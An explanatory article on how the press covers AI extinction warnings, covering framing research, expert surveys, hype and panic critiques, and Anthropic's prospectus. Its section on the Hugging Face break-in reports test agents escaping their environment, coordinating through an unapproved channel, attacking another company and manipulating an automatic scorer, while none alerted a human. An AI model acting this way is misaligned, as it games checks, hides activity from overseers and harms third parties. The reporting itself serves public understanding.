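# How news coverage of AI extinction risk affects public opinion, policy and researchers' careers

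## Extinction warnings and the press: background

Since 2023, some leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. These warnings are difficult for journalists to cover because the catastrophe has not happened and many of the people best placed to judge its likelihood work for AI companies, which have products to sell. Some editors have presented the warnings as news of a danger, others as salesmanship or panic, and many stories combine the two approaches. Critics and defenders of the coverage disagree about its accuracy and its effects on public opinion, legislation and researchers' careers.

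Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those their developers have not released. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, so "extinction risk" is the narrower term. The argument that frontier AI poses such a risk starts with how developers make it. They train a model by rewarding results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn to collect the reward in ways nobody intended. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but researchers who fear extinction expect it to become far worse once models can out-plan people and act on their own, since a system with the wrong goal would achieve more of that goal if nobody could switch it off. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, would shorten the time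 available to notice and fix the problem. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, an August 2026 newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, argues that if AI came to do all of that work, capabilities could advance too quickly for humans to oversee. AI models already generate 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, though writing code is only one part of research. Critics dispute several steps in the argument, above all the step from misbehaving software to human extinction. Many of them would rather see reporters spend their time on present harms, meaning those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs and damage to users' mental health.

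### Frames and agendas

Media scholars have terms for how news coverage affects audiences, but people who argue about AI stories tend to use them loosely.

A frame is the angle of a story. It selects some aspects of an event and so suggests what the problem is and who should act. The communication scholar Robert Entman described framing in roughly this way in 1993. Every story has a frame, even a careful one, so saying that an article "frames" AI as dangerous is not in itself a criticism.

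A framing effect is a change in people's judgement that comes from how an issue is presented, with the underlying facts held fixed. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981 asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When the same outcome was described to other students as 400 people dying, 22 percent did. Very little of the evidence offered for framing in the AI debate is this clean, because an alarming article and a reassuring one usually differ in the facts they report as well as in their angle.

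Agenda-setting is the power of news to influence which issues people think about, rather than their opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and found that the voters' ranking of the important issues closely matched the emphasis in the news, with a correlation above 0.9. The correlation could not show whether voters were following the news or the news was following voters, which is partly why later researchers turned to experiments. Salience is how much an issue weighs with a person against other issues. Someone may sincerely believe that AI could end humanity and still vote based on the price of groceries, so a poll that measures only whether people are worried does not measure salience.

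Until recently, few researchers had applied these ideas to extinction stories. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and early 2025. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, which record opinions without showing what produced them. Survey experiments, which can isolate a framing effect, made up 12.4 percent, and analyses of news media 3.2 percent. Artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was "almost absent" from the empirical studies. The reviewers searched for phrases such as "public perception" and "public trust", so they probably missed some research on journalism. Even so, claims made in early 2025 about how extinction stories affect readers were mostly extrapolations from research on other subjects.

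### One model under three headlines

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security weaknesses in software. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave selected partners access so they could fix important programs before attackers acquired similar tools.

The trade press covered Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos as a technical advance that also carried risks. SecurityWeek's headline, for example, called it "A Cybersecurity Breakthrough That Could Also Supercharge Attacks" (*Anthropic Unveils ‘Claude Mythos’*, 2026). New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman warned that bad actors with such a tool could hack nearly every major software system in the world. His column was reprinted in Puerto Rico by The San Juan Daily Star as *Anthropic’s restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (2026), and the warning also appears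 in NextDraft's *Restraint Constraint*. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, was more skeptical in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the testers had given the model an easier job than it would face in real life, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was an incremental improvement on its predecessors.

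So a reader could see the same announcement presented as a breakthrough, a threat or hype. Hype here means a claim that AI can do more, for good or ill, than the evidence supports. Depending on the angle, the coverage implies that security teams should hurry to patch their software, that governments should worry about who gets the model next, or that readers should calm down. The three writers also disagreed about how much better Mythos was than what came before, which is a question of fact that the choice of angle can't settle.

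Later events did not settle the question either. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), a little over a week after the company had filed confidentially to go public. The release could be read as proof that the danger had been exaggerated or that commercial interests had outweighed caution. Later that month, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models on security grounds, and by early July it had lifted the restrictions. None of the three headlines was about extinction, but the same three angles appear whenever the press covers extinction risk.

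### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory announced such a pause.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement one sentence long. Its signatories, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted the risk of extinction from AI to rank as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
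- From May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, left within days of each other, and Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to products. Other safety researchers resigned in the months and years that followed, several of them with public warnings.
- July 2026: AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A week after OpenAI admitted it, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace automated AI development.
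- September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and public attention surged. Center for AI Safety (2026) announced in its newsletter of 15 September that the resignation "Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye".
- November 2026: The news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

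### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and had reduced the usual safeguards for the tests. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that they were its own and said so the next day. It then asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, to examine what the agents had done. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment from it, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They looked mostly at the week from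 7 to 13 July and did not examine earlier incidents or OpenAI's response. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of these joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the testers had not intended this, but none alerted a human, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* points out. The damage appears to have been limited. But no person had ordered the attack, and OpenAI did not know about it until a week afterwards, so reporters could now cover loss of control, until then mostly a scenario in research papers, as a real event with dates and a victim. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the phrase soon reached general readers through stories such as Washington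 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The first stories, written in the days after 21 July, relied heavily on OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the solution to a test. An expert in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* compared them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key. Five weeks later the METR investigators concluded that this explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete. The agents already had a way to produce answers, and they spent most of their effort on making the automatic scorer accept those answers as honest work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer operated. There were also far more agents than early accounts had suggested.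 On both points the early coverage had made the incident look less disturbing than it was, whereas critics of AI alarm usually complain that coverage exaggerates the danger.

It is harder to say whether "rogue" was the right word. Many headlines used it, including *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that the word deflected some of the blame from OpenAI, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards and the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that, as far as anyone could tell, the agents had carried out the hack by themselves. The exact instructions would help show which view is right, but OpenAI left them out of its report, as Forlini noted.

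Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, sorted the reactions into three camps. Some people were in awe of what the models could do. Others saw the same ability as a threat and felt their warnings had been vindicated. A third group blamed the engineers who had built a bad test environment. These camps resemble the three angles on Mythos, except that here the sceptics could accept every fact in the story and still say that the press had blamed the wrong culprit. Most national outlets used the framing in OpenAI's announcement, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The idea that the whole affair was a marketing exercise is much weaker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* dismisses it as ridiculous, given that OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days.

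### What divides the parties

At the end of September, METR's president told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Few people dispute this need, but they disagree about whether news coverage meets it. Defenders of the coverage say reporters are finally passing on what many experts believe. Critics say reporters repeat companies' grand descriptions of their own products and neglect present harms and ordinary negligence.

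The underlying problem is that it is hard for readers to know which accounts to trust. The break-in is unusual because outside investigators could read some 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. Far more often, a reader has only a viral post by a former employee or the word of an anonymous source, whose identity the reporter knows but the reader does not. The people who know unreleased models best also have the most to lose by giving their names, and an outsider cannot easily tell a well-informed leak from office gossip or a company's preferred story.

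News coverage might change what people believe about AI, or only how often they think about it, or neither. The effects of coverage in 2026 are difficult to separate from the effects of the incidents themselves, because the two arrived together. A voter who grew more worried in August may have been reacting to the break-in, regardless of how reporters presented it. Legislators also had other sources of information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefed some of them in person. Among researchers, publicity could draw newcomers into safety work, push insiders to resign, or teach those who stay that they could lose their jobs for talking to a reporter.

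## The case for reporting extinction warnings prominently

Editors who lead with an extinction warning usually defend the decision by pointing to who gave it. They argue that people inside the AI companies work with models nobody outside can see, and that many of these people say publicly that AI could kill everyone. In the editors' view, a sincere warning of grave danger from people in a position to know is news even if no reporter can check it. They also argue that the public cannot consent to a risk it has not heard of.

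Insiders at AI companies know things that outsiders don't. Companies test their models before releasing them, and Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the general public. Insiders also know how good the safeguards are. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the remark. An outside critic making the same claim would have had to guess about tools that Pachocki's own staff build and use.

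Several AI insiders have also publicly estimated the chance of extinction. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it above 10 percent within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher estimates: about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. These figures aren't directly comparable, since Irving gave no time limit and Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. But defenders of the coverage care less about the exact figures than about who is giving them. *Who Can Say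 No?* (2026) describes them as "the people doing the work" rather than outside critics.

The largest public statement by insiders, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), is milder. Its 1,171 signatories warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond "our ability to understand or control" the systems. The statement does not mention extinction, so a reporter who cites the signatures as a count of people who fear it overstates what the signatories said.

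### Whether an uncheckable warning is news

On 9 September 2026, the morning after Coxon's post, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* made the argument most bluntly. In a note to readers, "Mike & Jim" (the Axios founders Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei) conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought that readers, especially members of Congress, needed to know that the creators of AI saw potentially catastrophic outcomes. The article acknowledged the charge that the companies were hyping their products. It responded that Axios reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded more and more frightened, and that ignoring people who see unreleased models would be "reckless".

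The case for prominent coverage is stronger than it first appears, because reporters can verify an important part of the story. They can't verify that AI could kill everyone, but they can check quite well whether senior people at the companies believe it, by confirming that their posts are genuine and asking colleagues whether they talk the same way in private. Similarly, if engineers building a dam said publicly that it might burst, a local paper would report the warning before anyone had inspected the concrete.

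The note is weaker as a defence of prominence. If a warning were impossible to appraise, an editor would have no reason to put it above the many other predictions of doom that newsrooms receive. Allen and VandeHei were already appraising the warning when they relied on months of interviews and the seniority of the people speaking. They could have appraised it further. An employee with access to an unreleased model can see what it can do and how it behaves in tests, but has to estimate the probability of extinction by an argument that outsiders can also examine. A reporter would probably learn more by asking insiders what they have seen than by asking how likely they think extinction is.

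The same article told readers that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat, although it had just quoted a post in which Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". Readers who needed to know what insiders believed got a softened version. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

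The premise about consent comes from medicine. A patient who has never heard that an operation can be fatal has not agreed to run that risk. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) quoted Coxon's complaint that the companies were "gambling with our lives". The complaint has force partly because the companies never asked the people whose lives are at risk. But a surgeon must also explain how likely death is and what the operation might cure, and must stop if the patient refuses. Newspaper readers can refuse only through politics, which may be why Axios singled out Congress. The premise therefore supports coverage that tells people how likely experts think the danger is, how much they disagree and what governments could do about it. It gives much weaker support to stories that say only that people could die.

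### What surveys of AI researchers show

A few dozen well-known people could be unrepresentative, so defenders of the coverage often cite surveys. The newest large survey with a published median for extinction is three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers in October 2023, and they published the results in a journal two years later. They contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, a response rate of about 15 percent. Everyone who reached the relevant part of the survey estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, and nearly everyone also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

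| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI causes such an outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, assuming machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

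The second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the researchers who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high, presumably because it led them to imagine a specific scenario. Wording affected other answers in the survey even more. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but they did not give even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation until 2116.

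AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead author, discusses an even larger effect from another study. When researchers mentioned some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the extinction estimates were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that someone who privately means 0.0001 percent would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5. That seems right, but the 5 percent is still a rough expression of unease, and a headline that presents it as a measurement overstates it.

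The questions behind the figure cover both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." AI Impacts concedes that shortening this to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because respondents may have had quite different catastrophes in mind.

Critics also object to the premise built into the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking in this way inherently promotes the idea of an existential threat. If many unworried researchers also declined, the median would be too high. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or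 no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else, which makes the result hard to attribute to a surplus of people who were already worried. This doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because people who have never considered a question will usually still give a number when asked for one on a form.

In the summer of 2024, University College London researchers invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey that asked, without prompting, what one thing about AI worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 percent named existential risk, against 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. The team gives a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses it analysed amount to about 4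 percent of the invitations.

This result is compatible with the 5 percent median, though some people treat it as a refutation. A researcher can think that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. The low figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, admits that it "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Adding the separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment would bring the total to at most about 10 percent, roughly level with malicious use. The survey does undermine the impression that extinction preoccupies the field.

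More recent surveys cover other questions. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the questions are too different to show by how much, and people can want a slowdown for many reasons.

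The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the newest expert estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. Part of the disagreement about the danger is therefore about how fast AI will progress. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

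### Like-minded insiders

Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median estimate was only a 5 percent chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. Hubinger puts the chance of everyone dying within ten years at least twice as high. Either people inside the labs know something the panel doesn't, or something about the labs inflates their estimates.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and supporter of openly released models, takes the second view. In the newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees, perhaps not a majority, agree with Coxon, but he doubts their judgement. He writes that people at the labs, Anthropic especially, "operate with a religious energy", and that living among them distorts anyone's sense of technical progress. Many of them bet on AI early and have been right repeatedly, which makes them confident about their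 next forecast even though it could be wrong. Lambert expects recursive self-improvement to run into human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities, and he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He does worry about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure.

If Lambert is right about the culture, alarm among ten colleagues is much weaker evidence than alarm among ten people who formed their views independently. Selection can shift the estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a lightly adapted version of the 2023 extinction question before the event began. The audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent for the AI researchers. Two years of progress and the changed wording may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on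 existential risk are not a representative sample.

The usual reply is that people outside the labs are worried too. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has worked mostly at a university. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the risk as 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's as 20 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate as a 20 percent probability "that it turns out catastrophic", which is broader than extinction. Their example shows that people can reach this view without working at a frontier lab, but it doesn't settle whether the view is correct, because Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, appears on the same list at under 0.01 percent.

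Defenders sometimes add that the unworried have not studied the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to basic safety concepts. But people who already worry are more likely to do the reading, so the finding doesn't show whether the worry or the reading came first. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought hard about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or only somewhat higher odds than those who hadn't. The ordinary respondents are better evidence than the famous outsiders, but they support a weaker claim than the one in the headlines, which is that many AI researchers will not rule out extinction or something close to it. Far fewer have shown that they share the labs' double-digit odds within a decade.

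### When both sides mislead

Reporters normally handle a disputed claim by quoting someone who believes it and someone who doesn't. This informs readers when knowledgeable people are divided, but it creates false balance when the evidence is heavily on one side, because equal space makes the dispute look even.

Climate change is the standard example of false balance in news coverage. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles that four leading US newspapers ran between 1988 and 2002. They reported in 2004 that about 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although climate scientists by then broadly agreed that humans were contributing. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts took each side of a question. Adding a comment from one expert on each side made people perceive less agreement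 among the experts, even with the totals in front of them.

The comparison with climate coverage fails because nobody has an agreed way to measure the chance that AI kills everyone. On that comparison, an editor who quotes a sceptic beside every extinction warning is repeating the mistake of giving climate sceptics equal weight. But climate scientists had temperature records, and models that rivals could test against them. Published guesses about AI extinction run from LeCun's 0.01 percent or less to 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, so there is no measured consensus for an editor to hide by quoting LeCun beside Hinton.

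Quoting one person who predicts extinction and one who dismisses the risk can still mislead by leaving out the views in between. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 70 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority. The two people quoted would represent very few of these respondents. Some claims in an extinction story need no opposing quote. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, and a source who denied it would deserve no space. Claims about the odds of extinction do need an opposing quote, and any percentage needs the exact question behind it, because the headline may otherwise describe a respondent who feared permanent disempowerment as someone who expects everyone to die.

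## The case that extinction coverage is hype or panic

People who think the press exaggerates extinction risk fall into two camps that mostly distrust each other. Critics of the AI industry think extinction talk makes the companies' products sound more impressive and draws attention away from present harms. Most of them want tighter rules for what the companies already do. Critics of "AI panic", many of them investors or supporters of fast development, think a small, well-funded movement is spreading fear that leads to bad laws. When a story describes someone from either camp only as a sceptic, readers don't learn what that person objects to.

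### The industry's critics

In March 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors responded to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. They wrote that the harms worth regulating came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the institute's letter focused on speculative versions of problems that already existed. For instance, it discussed whether machines would take all the jobs, when AI companies were already using artists' work without paying for it.

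Critics who see extinction coverage as hype object to what Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, called "criti-hype" in 2021. This is criticism that accepts a seller's boasts about a product and presents them as dangers. For example, a documentary that claims social media can control its users' minds is repeating what the platforms tell their advertisers.

Critics charge that extinction warnings serve as marketing for AI companies. A company that says its product might end humanity implies that the product is very powerful, and investors will pay for that power. A reporter who repeats the warning without checking how powerful the product is gives the company free advertising. Pointing out that the researchers are sincere doesn't answer this charge, because a warning can work as advertising even if nobody is lying. A better answer is that a warning can help the company and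 still be true. People with no product to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, give similar warnings.

The distraction hypothesis holds that extinction coverage takes attention away from AI's present harms, because the public and legislators can attend to only so many things. That conclusion doesn't follow if extinction stories displace celebrity news instead, or if people who fear rogue agents also become more willing to regulate chatbots. Researchers have since tested the hypothesis in an experiment on readers.

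In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) describes what looks like distraction. Anthropic's prospectus discusses catastrophe and rogue agents at length but mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks, which includes a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people and the traumatic work of Kenyan content moderators. But the prospectus probably has these omissions because its purpose is to warn shareholders about losing money, and harm to a moderator in Nairobi does not usually cost them any.

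### The critics of "AI panic"

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote *The Techlash*, blames the fear of AI extinction on two overlapping movements outside the AI companies. One is the rationalists, who formed around the LessWrong forum, and the other is effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Newsrooms had their own reason to listen, since a Guardian writer reported that an article on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Weiss-Blatt concludes that readers mistake a funded campaign for a spontaneous expert consensus, and asks reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for it.

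That is a reasonable request, but an idea can be right whoever funds it, and donations to advocacy groups can't easily explain why ordinary AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent in the 2023 survey. Disclosure would also complicate Weiss-Blatt's story, because all three donors put money into Anthropic in its early years, Bankman-Fried through his companies. The same questions apply to the other side, since the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million in 2025 to oppose restrictive AI laws.

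Critics who make the stronger charge of regulatory capture argue that fear creates demand for rules whose costs large companies can absorb and start-ups cannot, so the largest companies gain from spreading fear. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of this strategy in October 2025. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned, Sacks said Anthropic's share offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

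Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had made a subtler version of the charge in 2023, borrowing an idea from economics about Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the laws were good for business. On this view, people who sincerely warn about AI can still help those who would profit from restricting it.

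The best reply to the charge that AI rules protect large companies from small competitors is that the rules can fall mainly on the large companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The charge has more force against licensing schemes, or against limits on models that anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that rules made out of fear of superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies. Andreessen reaches the same conclusion, though he agrees with them about little else.

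### Who pays for AI reporting

Critics also object to donors funding journalism, saying that people who want the public to worry about AI are buying coverage that will have that effect. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career reporters and helps pay for them to work in established newsrooms. Its backers have included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's main grant-maker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

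The center replies that the host newsrooms assign and edit the stories and that donors have no say in them. Funders of journalism generally defend themselves in a similar way, saying that they pay for reporters' time on a subject many newsrooms can't afford to cover and leave the conclusions to the reporters. These answers address the crudest complaint, that donors order stories, better than the complaint that funding influences which subjects get covered. A donor who never reads a draft can still increase the number of reporters interested in extinction, and therefore the number of stories about it. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would show whether this happens.

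AI companies also pay for journalism. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to fund Axios's expansion into four more American cities, and Axios has published some of the most prominent stories about AI extinction risk. Even if funding determined coverage in a simple way, it would be hard to predict Axios's slant, because OpenAI would want more extinction stories if they work as marketing and fewer if they spread panic.

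### What a believer and a cynic would say

Suppose one AI company believes its warnings and another invented them to impress investors. Both would warn about AI in general terms and call themselves the responsible ones. Both would probably also keep building AI, the second to make money and the first because it fears that someone more careless would otherwise build it first.

Much of the public argument is about company behaviour that could reflect either hype or sincere concern. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting of it to investors as a competitive advantage, Direct Message News reported. Although this looks bad, a company that sincerely thought it was in a race would also behave this way. Samuel Marks of Anthropic has said that commercial pressure is one reason developers push ahead with a technology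 they think could cause extinction, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

A company that issued warnings only as marketing, however, would say that its future models may be too powerful, which helps sell them, rather than admit that it has lost track of its present ones. It would also change the subject once the warnings hurt its business, as they had by the middle of 2026. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's prospectus would list public anger at AI companies as a risk to the business.

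It is hard to believe that Coxon's resignation was a stunt to promote the share sale. Evan Hubinger responded to it by saying publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that no bank underwriting a share sale wants such a headline weeks before it meets investors. It also concedes that five years of talk about existential risk had done Anthropic very little harm and had set it apart from its competitors. Such talk helped with hiring too, since Coxon joined because of the company's reputation for safety. The claim that these warnings are marketing is therefore much more plausible as an account of Anthropic's brand than of what happened that week in September.

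### Anthropic's prospectus

The day after Coxon's post, the AI investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was honest, the risk had better appear in its S-1, the registration form an American company files before first selling shares to the public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quoted him calling this the best test of whether the company really believed in the risk.

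A filing is better evidence than a post because people can sue over it. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, anyone who buys the shares can sue the signatories and directors if the document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one needed to avoid misleading people. A post on X about human extinction carries no comparable liability. But the law mostly penalises companies for saying too little about their risks, so lawyers tend to list everything, and long, generic lists tend to fare better with courts and regulators. A disclosure's value as evidence therefore depends on the particular sentence.

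Anthropic's IPO filing became public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages in the filing from SpaceX, a rocket and AI company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Lawyers write these sections to protect companies from liability, so their length is weak evidence of how serious the risks are.

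The sentence in Anthropic's S-1 that attracted most attention reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fortune's headline was *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), but the sentence says only that people have these concerns. It would be true even if every executive privately dismissed them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, read the document closely and complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down "quite a lot".

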